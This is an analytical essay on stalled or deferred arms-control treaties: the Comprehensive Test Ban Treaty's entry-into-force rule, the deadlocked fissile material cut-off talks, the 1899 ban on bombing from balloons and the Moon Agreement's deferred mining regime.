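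Several governments proposed ways to bring the treaty into force even if a listed state refused to join. The United States suggested that 95% of the listed states might be enough, or that the states that had ratified could hold a conference and waive the requirement. On 20 June Ramaker proposed that if the listed states had not all joined after five years, 75 ratifications would bring the treaty into force, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference, which could then decide by a two-thirds majority. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected his proposal. President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon in late June, and the British government told Weston to be more flexible. The new instruction came too late, and on 28 June Ramaker submitted the text with the list of 44.

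India had told the Conference on 20 June that it would not join the treaty as it stood. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in July that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". Johnson thinks the main powers did want a working treaty, and blames overwork, rivalry and a late start. She also reports that a former American official remembered a Russian message suggesting that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Geneva talks missed their deadline. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India.

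Under the compromise that survived, the states that had ratified could hold a conference three years after the treaty opened for signature and decide by consensus how to speed up the remaining ratifications. Ramaker assured India that this did not mean sanctions. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), some delegates called it a "handwringing conference". The ratifying states also cannot amend the treaty to shorten the list of states that must ratify. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), allows amendments only after entry into force, so all 44 listed states must ratify before anyone can propose removing one.

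### Nine missing states

In July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for its entry into force. The latest ratification was Tonga's, on 7 July (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring entry into force closer. Of the nine missing states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but never ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

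Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in 1997. Republican leaders left it in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch small tests and that American warheads would remain reliable without testing, the same objections that Carter had faced in 1978.

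Article XIV made it easier for the Senate to reject the test ban. When the Senate considered the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, the treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States, so the Clinton administration could warn that Americans would lose important posts and a say in decisions. Rejecting the test ban meant no such loss, because that treaty could not take effect without the United States. This removed one of the administration's better arguments, though it was probably not decisive, since the United States has also stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect without it in 1994. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek the Senate's approval of the test ban "immediately and aggressively" but never did.

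In November 2023 President Putin revoked Russia's ratification, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The treaty's withdrawal clause requires six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving, but it applies only to parties. A treaty that is not in force has no parties, so Russia could revoke its ratification without meeting those requirements. The number of named states that had not ratified rose from eight to nine.

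Two years later President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant, and some people thought he meant missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China denied Trump's accusation that they were already testing. Experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it has less to learn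 from another one than its rivals do.

Early in 2026 the United States made a more specific accusation, that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the seismic data for that day as inconclusive. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the secret testing that Washington alleges. The experiment imitated a bomb exploding in a cavern, a way to hide tests that RAND physicists worked out in the late 1950s.

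### The arithmetic of unanimity

A rule that requires every state on a long list to join is hard to satisfy even when each state is very likely to join. Suppose that each of the 44 states joins independently with probability *p*. The chance that all of them join is *p*⁴⁴. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least 42 join, which is roughly what the American proposal of 95% would have required.

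| Chance that each state joins | Chance that all 44 join | Chance that at least 42 join |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64% | 99% |
| 98% | 41% | 94% |
| 95% | 10% | 62% |
| 90% | 1% | 17% |

Each state on the list would have to be about 99.8% likely to join for there to be a 90% chance that all of them would. The chemical treaty required ratification by any 65 states, which was much easier to achieve. If each of 190 states had an even chance of ratifying, the chance that at least 65 would do so was more than 99.9%.

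But governments' decisions depend on one another. When the General Assembly adopted the test ban in 1996, Pakistan said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean that it was waiting for India to sign. A 2010 article published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation predicted that China would probably ratify if the United States did, and that others might follow. Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position.

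These links raise the chance of unanimity for any given *p*, because fewer separate decisions have to favor joining. If the 44 states moved in ten blocs and each bloc had a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all of them would join would be about 60%, compared with 10% if each state decided independently. The links also make refusals come in groups. If each state decided independently with a 95% chance of joining, about two would be missing on average, but nine are. States can also get stuck waiting for each other when each would join second but none will go first.

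The assumption that every state is equally likely to join distorts the table more. India had said before the list was final that it would not join, and the chance that all 44 states join cannot be higher than the chance that the least willing one does. Naming a state may also make it less willing, since it can then withhold its signature to win concessions. India's withdrawal of its monitoring stations suggests that pressure from the clause had some effect of this kind. The table therefore understates the chance of joining for states that were ready to move together, and greatly overstates the chance that every state would join from a list that included a declared opponent.

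### Treaties with other rules

| Treaty | What had to happen first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | All states in the region join, unless a ratifying state waives this for itself | Eleven states bound by 1969, the last joined in 2002 |
| NPT, 1968 | Three named nuclear powers and any 40 others ratify | In force in 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states ratify | In force in 1997 |
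| START II, 1993 | Both states ratify | Never in force |
| Test ban, 1996 | All 44 listed states ratify | Not in force in 2026 |
| Adapted treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 1999 | All 30 parties ratify | Never in force |

Johnson argues that the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required every state with nuclear capabilities to join. China and France stayed out for more than twenty years.

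The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its basic rule for taking effect was stricter than the test ban's. Every state in the region had to ratify, the outside powers concerned had to ratify two protocols, and the parties had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. But any state could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, and by 1969 the treaty bound enough states for them to set up a regional agency. Brazil and Chile ratified without using the waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind them, and Argentina had only signed. The treaty took full effect for all three in 1994. Cuba, the last state in the region to join, did so in 2002.

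The waiver let the willing states go ahead for 25 years, so there was a working treaty to join when the others were ready. It probably was not what persuaded the holdouts. In Argentina and Brazil, civilian governments had replaced military ones, and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

Mexico and Australia suggested a similar waiver for the test ban. It would have met much of China's concern, because China could have waited for India without making everyone else wait. Other delegations objected that Tlatelolco relied on separate agreements between each state and the IAEA, whereas the test ban needed a shared monitoring network that somebody had to run and pay for. That was a reasonable worry in 1996, but the signatories have since built most of the network even though the treaty is not in force.

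A state can also add a condition after negotiators have agreed on a simple entry rule. START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. The US Senate approved it in 1996. When the Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, it made entry into force conditional on American approval of a set of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Many Republican senators wanted to end the 1972 treaty, and the Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

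The second case began with a 1990 treaty that limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe. It set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which soon ceased to exist. At a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, the 30 parties signed an adapted version with a ceiling for each country. Russia also promised there to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to reduce its forces and close some bases in Georgia. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept those promises, a form of linkage. Russia said it had done what the treaty required, while NATO pointed to the Russian troops still in Moldova. Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004, suspended its part in the original treaty in 2007 and left the original in 2023.

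Both conditions addressed real concerns. Russia feared that missile defences would weaken a smaller arsenal, and Moldova and Georgia did not want Russian troops on their soil. But each condition depended on a decision the treaty did not govern, and each let opponents of arms control block the treaty without arguing against it directly.

### How far an unratified treaty binds

The test ban already has some legal effect, because its signatories must not defeat its object and purpose. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers said that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that object and purpose, and the Security Council noted their statement in Resolution 2310, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). On this view the United States, China and Russia are all legally obliged not to test.

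The obligation is easier to escape than those of a treaty in force. A signatory can end it by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified is bound only if entry into force is "not unduly delayed". After thirty years, Britain or France could plausibly argue that entry into force has been unduly delayed. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so the duty does not apply to them, though the Security Council has separately ordered North Korea to stop testing.

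According to the CTBTO, states have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No signatory has openly tested since the treaty opened for signature. This does not prove that signing stopped them, since governments that wanted to test had good reason not to sign. But China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States all signed after testing regularly for decades.

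The signatories have also built much of the verification system. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect seismic waves, radioactive particles and gases, and sound in the air and the oceans. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the system was about 60% complete, and about 20 stations detected the explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, it now works better than the negotiators expected. It still depends on government funding, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that money problems were threatening its work. Its success may also weaken the case for ratifying, because a signatory can use the data without accepting the rest of the treaty.

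The system lacks inspectors because the executive council that would approve their visits will not exist until the treaty is in force. The Arms Control Association says that this has left governments without an important way to investigate events such as the one at Lop Nur. An easier entry rule would not by itself have solved this problem, because inspectors could visit China only if China had ratified, though it might have put more pressure on China to do so. In the meantime, the association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites, an idea that campaigners raised in 2005 and some governments dismissed as premature. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

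Some supporters go further and argue that customary international law now bans nuclear tests for every state, whether or not it has signed. Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Only three countries have openly tested in thirty years, so the practice is strong. Supporters can also point to the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, which neither France nor China joined. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its Pacific tests, arguing that the ban had become law for every state, and France soon moved its tests underground.

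The evidence that states think they are legally obliged is weaker. The nuclear powers have usually described their moratoriums as voluntary, and governments that keep calling for the treaty's entry into force seem to accept that something is missing without it. India, Pakistan and North Korea rejected the rule from the start, which would normally count against binding them to it. The Court did not settle the question in the French case either, because it found in 1974 that France had already bound itself by publicly promising to stop atmospheric tests. A nuclear power could therefore make its own moratorium legally binding by declaring that it meant to be bound, without waiting for the other 43 states.

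## Agreeing on the goal and leaving the scope open: fissile material talks

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to seek a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. In the same month it backed the test ban talks, which produced a text in less than three years. But negotiators on fissile material have met for only a few weeks, in 1998. Nearly every government concerned says it wants the treaty, but they have never agreed whether it should cover only future production or also existing stocks.

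### What a production ban would limit

Fissile material can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. The two kinds that matter most are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, though weapon designers usually want more than 90%. Plutonium forms in a reactor when another isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

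Making fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, and it usually takes large plants that are difficult to hide. If those plants stopped producing it for weapons, no state could build more warheads than its existing stock allowed. Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, therefore described the treaty as a numerical cap on nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

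How tightly the cap would constrain a state depends on how much fissile material it already has, because the material lasts for thousands of years. The table gives estimates for the start of 2025 from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

| State | Highly enriched uranium for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | Declared a halt? | Still producing for weapons? |
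|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | Yes | No |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | Yes | No |
| France | 25 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | No | Probably not |
| Pakistan | 5.5 | 0.62 | No | Yes |
| India | None | 0.73 | No | Yes |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 | No | Probably |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 | No | Yes |

A bomb can contain as little as 4 kilograms of plutonium. At 4 kilograms per warhead, Russia has enough plutonium for about 22,000 warheads, the United States for about 9,600 and China for roughly 700. Khan (2026), in *High-Level Segment of Conference on Disarmament (CD) 2026*, cites Western estimates that Russia has about 4,300 warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 600. A ban on new production could therefore soon limit China while leaving Russia and the United States a wide margin.

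### The Shannon mandate

The 1993 resolution called for a treaty that would be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". It mentioned production but not stocks. Earlier resolutions that included stocks had passed by overwhelming majorities but never by consensus, according to the Acronym Institute's *Fissile Ban* (1995).

In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament asked Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, to find terms on which its members would negotiate. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt held out for a mandate that explicitly included stocks. The five recognised nuclear powers and India insisted on the wording of the resolution. Most other members thought the treaty should deal with stocks, but feared that demanding this from the start would prevent any talks. They were willing to begin by capping the five powers' production and introducing some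 checks on India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT.

*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (1995) offered the Conference a mandate that repeated the resolution's wording and directed a committee to negotiate a ban on production. Shannon added that delegations disagreed on whether the mandate covered past production or the management of existing material, but all had agreed that it did not prevent anyone from raising these subjects in the committee.

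The ambiguity was deliberate and let each side believe it had won. The nuclear powers and India had a mandate to ban production, which they took to mean future production, while Pakistan and its allies had a written record that existing stocks could be discussed. But Pakistan had gained only the right to raise the subject, and no other government had promised to accept any limit on its stocks.

Leaving a hard question for later is often sensible. The chemical weapons talks, for example, began long before Moscow accepted challenge inspections. Shannon's formula secured a negotiating mandate, the first step toward a binding commitment, by postponing the argument over scope until governments were drafting a text. Postponing the argument helps only if the drafting begins.

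The committee did not meet in 1995. Shannon was to chair it, but he left for another post while members argued over other subjects. The Conference never appointed his proposed replacement, the Iranian ambassador. In May the NPT's parties also called for the talks, as part of the bargain over extending that treaty.

### Linkage and the American change of mind

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That August the Conference finally set up the committee, which had only a few weeks to work before the annual session ended. In 1999 members could not agree to re-establish it, according to the UN's information service in Geneva (UN Geneva, 2009).

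The fissile material talks were held up mainly because states linked them to other subjects. China was worried by American plans for missile defences and wanted negotiations on weapons in space. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The United States was willing to discuss these subjects but not to negotiate on them. China's demand had some logic, since a country that expects an enemy to shoot down some of its missiles may want more warheads, and therefore more fissile material. But under the consensus rule, any state with such a demand could hold up the talks until others met it.

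In 2003 China accepted discussions on space instead of negotiations, which removed one obstacle to the talks. In July 2004 the United States created another. It still supported a fissile material treaty but had concluded that nobody could verify one effectively. It argued that an adequate inspection system would be too intrusive and expensive, and would still leave doubts.

The United States had made a similar argument against the biological weapons protocol, but it was less convincing for fissile material. IAEA inspectors already monitored enrichment and reprocessing plants in countries without nuclear weapons. There are few of these plants, they are large, and inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out. Submarine fuel and former military sites would have been harder to inspect, because governments keep much about them secret. The change also broke with the Shannon mandate, which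 required an effectively verifiable treaty.

In May 2006 the United States presented a draft treaty without inspections, under which each party would monitor the others by its own means. The draft did not cover existing stocks and would have lasted 15 years unless the parties extended it. It would have taken effect once the five recognised nuclear powers had ratified, so India and Pakistan could not have held it up, as any of the 44 listed states can hold up the test ban. Many delegations wanted verification, and the Conference never negotiated on the draft. President Obama reversed the American position in April 2009 and called for a verifiable treaty.

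### The programme that nobody carried out

On 29 May 2009 the Conference adopted its first programme of work in ten years, to applause, according to *CD adopts a programme of work* (2009) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings. Under the Conference on Disarmament's *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (2009), known as CD/1864, one working group would negotiate a fissile material treaty on the Shannon terms. Three others would discuss nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and assurances that nuclear powers would not attack states without nuclear weapons. Members who had insisted on linkage got a working group on each of the Conference's four "core issues", but only the fissile material group could negotiate.

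The dispute over scope resurfaced the same day. India said the treaty would cover only future production, and that India would not accept obligations that hindered its weapons programme or civil nuclear plans. Pakistan said it could not carry out a treaty unless it included verification and stocks.

The programme applied only to the 2009 session, which ended in September, and the Conference still had to appoint chairs and agree on a timetable. Reaching Critical Will reported that the United States asked members to pledge to adopt a programme every year until they had completed the treaty. Several delegations, including Iran's, warned against haste, according to UN Geneva. In August the president of the Conference deleted a disputed paragraph from an accompanying statement and asked whether anyone objected to the arrangements. Zamir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, noted that delegations had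 only recently received the documents, and the Conference postponed the decision.

On 21 August Pakistan asked for equal time for all four core issues (Baeidi 2009, *Pakistan's position on Implementation of the Programme of Work*), which would have given the three discussion groups as much time as the negotiation. Japan complained that the Conference could not carry out its own consensus decision, according to UN Geneva. The session ended without agreement on the arrangements, and the programme lapsed.

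Because the Conference also decides timetables by consensus, Pakistan could accept the negotiations in May and block them in August without rejecting the treaty or the mandate. Since 2010 Pakistan has openly opposed starting talks on the Shannon terms.

### Expert groups and discussions since 2014

Supporters then turned to the General Assembly, where Pakistan had no veto. The Assembly set up a group of experts from 25 countries, which met in 2014 and 2015, and a preparatory group of the same size, which met in 2017 and 2018. Neither had authority to negotiate. They examined definitions, verification, legal arrangements and ways of dealing with stocks, and left the choices to future negotiators. Their work was useful preparation, but they could not settle the dispute with Pakistan, which refused to take part.

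The Conference has also returned to discussion. In 2025 it had five subsidiary bodies, including one on nuclear disarmament that met on six days. The annual report, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records that this body discussed "areas of possible convergence related to the possible future work" it might do. The report uses the same wording for the other four.

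In September 2025 twelve governments that support a cut-off, including the United States, Britain and France, held their first ministerial meeting. China, Russia, India and Pakistan do not belong to the group. A few weeks later the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, considered its yearly resolution on the Conference. One paragraph called on members to bear the 2009 programme in mind. Pakistan voted against that paragraph but for the resolution as a whole. It had joined the consensus in previous years despite reservations, but now said that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility".

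Egypt, like Pakistan, had doubts about scope. According to a United Nations transcript, it called for "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty", which is diplomatic shorthand for including stocks. The linked disputes also continued. That autumn, UN members split 123 to 52 over a resolution on weapons in space, according to the United Nations.

In February 2026 the United States criticised China at the Conference for being the only recognised nuclear power without a declared production halt. Khan reports that Pakistan mentioned its own proposal for a new negotiating mandate that would include stocks.

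Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference in August. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, said that when passengers on a bus cannot agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault, according to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). He had a point, since the Conference had negotiated the chemical weapons ban under essentially the same rules, but those rules also let Pakistan block the fissile material talks.

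### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan's first argument is that a cut-off would preserve an existing gap between it and India. According to UN Geneva, Pakistan told the Conference in June 2009 that a treaty that only made existing halts in production legally binding would "freeze the asymmetries".

Current estimates do not show such a gap in the material set aside for weapons. India's 0.73 tonnes of plutonium would make about 180 bombs at 4 kilograms each, and Pakistan's 0.62 tonnes about 155. Pakistan also has 5.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 200 more bombs at the IAEA's assumed 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. India has roughly 6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but it is for submarine reactors, and SIPRI estimates that India enriches it to only 30% to 45%.

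India's advantage is in its civil programme, which holds about 11 tonnes, give or take 6, of power-reactor plutonium that international inspectors do not monitor. SIPRI does not count this as directly available for weapons, because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. But it is usable in bombs, and even at 8 kilograms each, 11 tonnes would be enough for nearly 1,400. A treaty covering only future production might let India move this existing plutonium into weapons later.

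Pakistan also argues that stocks matter more than new production, which is plainly right for the largest arsenals. Producing 30 kilograms of plutonium a year would double Pakistan's stock in about 20 years but add less than 0.1% a year to the American one. Pakistan therefore calls the treaty "cost-free" for its main advocates. France, for example, stopped production in the 1990s, yet it plans to expand its arsenal and has said that it will use material from its old warheads when it needs new ones, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts.

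Pakistan exaggerates when it speaks of "thousands of tons" of stocks, since the world has about 1,240 tonnes of fissile material for weapons. Russia and the United States hold more than 90% of that. Cutting their stocks would be real disarmament, but it would not change the balance between India and Pakistan.

Finally, Pakistan argues that India's civil nuclear deals widen the gap. India and the United States agreed in 2005 to cooperate, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. India can now buy foreign uranium for its inspected power reactors and save its own for weapons. It also decided not to open any reprocessing plants to IAEA inspectors. Pakistan has sought a similar exemption without success. Its concern is reasonable, although India's small stock of weapons plutonium suggests India has made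 limited use of the opportunity so far.

Even if Pakistan is right about all this, talks may still be worth starting. Pakistan could raise the issue of existing stocks under the Shannon mandate, and the Conference could not adopt a text without its consent. Pakistan could also refuse to sign. These safeguards may not reassure it much, since supporters of a treaty could take a text to the General Assembly, as they did with the test ban.

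Delaying a cut-off is also an odd way to deal with a growing gap, because an earlier cut-off would have frozen the gap when it was smaller. Delay makes more sense if Pakistan wanted time to build up its own stock. At the start of 2025 Pakistan was operating four reactors that make plutonium for weapons, at least two of which started up after 2009.

A treaty could meet the strongest part of Pakistan's complaint without affecting anyone's warheads. The parties could promise never to use existing civilian plutonium in weapons and let inspectors account for it. India would probably resist, because its breeder programme depends on this material. Pakistan would also have to accept limits on its own future production, and might decide the trade was not worth it.

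### Whether Pakistan shelters others

Pakistan denies that it alone is responsible for the deadlock. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Akram told the First Committee that there was no consensus on the other core issues either. He was right, and other governments may be letting Pakistan take the blame for a delay that suits them.

China has the clearest motive, since it has the least room to expand its arsenal without new material. It has completed two large reprocessing plants and has not reported its civilian plutonium since its declaration for 2016. Zhang (2026) writes that China's second large breeder reactor probably began trial operation in the autumn of 2026. The reactors have so far used Russian fuel, and Russia's terms bar China from using the resulting plutonium for military purposes, but China may switch to its own fuel. These plants could all be for electricity, as China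 says, and China welcomed the 2009 programme. Still, a treaty would require China to open the plants to inspection and give up the option of using their output in weapons.

India also has reasons to delay, since it is still producing plutonium for weapons. Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, would face questions about its reactor at Dimona. Because Pakistan objects to the talks, none of these governments has had to show how firmly it supports a treaty. If Pakistan lifted its objection, any that wanted to stop the talks would have to object openly.

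### Production halts and the pressure for a treaty

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each declared a voluntary halt to producing fissile material for weapons. China seems to have stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1987 and military plutonium in 1991, but it resists a public commitment, which would prevent it from restarting without breaking its word. India and Pakistan are producing fissile material for weapons, North Korea continues to make plutonium, and Israel probably does too.

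This interim restraint has kept the largest producers from adding to their weapons stocks for decades. But it also makes a treaty less urgent, because the four governments already have much of what a cut-off would give them, without admitting inspectors. They mainly lack a limit on China, India and Pakistan, and they have not been willing to offer much in return for one, such as cuts in their own stocks or negotiations on space weapons.

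The 1992 law behind the American test moratorium set an end date for testing, which gave Washington a reason to make other countries stop too. The halts in fissile material production have no deadline, and governments with hundreds of tonnes in store can continue them almost indefinitely. The halts have probably weakened the pressure for a treaty, but ending them would hardly help, because renewed production would give more states a reason to oppose it.

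Britain's plans show why the definition of a halt matters. In June 2026 it formally asked Urenco, a uranium enrichment company partly owned by the British government, to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines use weapon-grade uranium. The government told Parliament that the programme was consistent with its 1995 moratorium, which covers only material for nuclear weapons. The moratorium's wording supports this, but IPFM's *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) argues that Britain will have to prove that it is not diverting the fuel to weapons to keep the moratorium credible. The United States will face the same problem if it resumes making weapon-grade uranium for its own naval reactors, as it plans to do.

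Governments have also loosened their promises about existing material. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium, which it had suspended in 2016. The United States cancelled its own plan to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and is offering nearly 20 tonnes to companies that want to make reactor fuel. A cut-off would leave these decisions to each government if it covered only future production and did not bar states from returning surplus material to weapons.

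## Waiting for a technology to arrive: landmines, lunar mining and bombing from the air

States had been making fissile material for half a century when they agreed to seek a ban on producing more. Governments have also made promises about activities that had barely begun, such as bombing from the air, or not begun at all, such as mining the Moon. Landmines were an old weapon, but governments promised to give them up only once engineers found a substitute. In each case somebody had to judge when the technology was ready.

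### Bombing from balloons

In 1899, 26 governments met in The Hague for a peace conference that the Russian tsar had proposed. Russia's programme included a proposed ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale by then, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but there was much speculation about what aircraft might do in a war.

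The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. Balloons drifted with the wind and could not hit a chosen target, so their bombs might fall on anyone. Crozier argued that a more accurate aircraft might one day shorten battles and save lives, and that governments should not permanently give up a weapon they had no experience of. The final text, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Declaration (IV,1)*, covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only to wars between its parties, and stopped applying if a state outside the declaration joined the fighting.

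The 1899 ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons expired on 4 September 1905. By then Count Zeppelin had flown a steerable airship and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had accepted the ban, but none of them signed when a second conference renewed it in 1907. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new version. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, relied on its navy for protection, so by 1907 it probably had more to fear from aircraft than to gain.

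The UK Foreign Office's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) shows that the new ban was to last until the close of a third peace conference. Governments expected to hold that conference in about 1915, but the First World War began in 1914 and the conference never met. The declaration is therefore still formally in force.

The declaration has restrained almost nobody. In November 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in war, on Ottoman troops. Italy had not signed the declaration, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it. Germany was not a party in either world war, which left Britain free to bomb as well. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed it. The closest to a fair test came in 1965, when India and Pakistan went to war. Both had inherited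 Britain's ratification, so the ban applied between them, but both air forces bombed the other side and neither government seems to have treated the declaration as an obstacle.

The 1907 conference also adopted a rule on the same subject with no time limit. Bombarding undefended towns had long been unlawful, and the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover aircraft. The rule protected few people in the Second World War, but it remained law, and prosecutors and other lawyers could cite it afterwards. Because it restricted targets rather than aircraft, governments had less reason to abandon it as aircraft improved.

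### Mining the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon as territory but does not mention mining. In 1979 the General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, under which the Moon's natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind". Article 11(5), which *UNISPACE +50* (2018) quotes, commits the parties to setting up an international regime for mining "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special regard for poorer countries and those that had helped explore the Moon.

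The drafters had a good reason to leave the details for later. Diplomats were then writing full rules for mining the deep seabed, years before anyone could mine it, and those rules kept several industrial countries out of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Most of them joined only after a 1994 agreement removed much of what they objected to.

But Article 11(5) of the Moon Agreement does not define "feasible". Apollo astronauts had brought home 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil by 1972, so collecting the material was feasible before the Agreement existed, but selling it at a profit is still not feasible. The words "about to become" also require states to make a forecast, and forecasts of space travel have been poor. The L5 Society, an American group that campaigned against the Agreement, hoped for a space colony by 1995 and used the slogan "L5 in '95", but no colony has been built.

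The Agreement gives the parties a way to decide together. Once it has been in force for five years, a third of them can ask for a review conference, and if a majority agrees, the conference must consider the mining regime in light of new technology. This is better than most deferred pledges, which leave the judgement to the state that made them. According to the United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979), the treaty took effect on 11 July 1984 after ratification by Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay. But none of these five states could send a mining expedition to the Moon, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever joined.

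The L5 Society objected to the wait itself, arguing that the article amounted to a ban on mining until governments agreed on the regime. The Carter administration replied that companies could go ahead in the meantime. Even if the administration was right, a company would have had to invest without knowing what rules would later apply to its mine. The US Senate never voted on the Agreement.

The Agreement required the General Assembly to consider after ten years whether to revise it. In 1994 the UN's space committee recommended taking no further action for the time being, and the Assembly accepted this. The parties have never called a review conference.

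Meanwhile, other governments made their own rules. A 2015 American law gives US citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a political declaration that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. The same year NASA, the American space agency, offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil from companies, one of which bid a dollar. NASA wanted to establish that a company could own and sell the soil.

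According to a United Nations paper, the Moon Agreement had 18 parties in 2019, and most members of the space committee had not ratified it. Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the Agreement in January 2024, which reduced the number to 17. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both the Accords and the Agreement.

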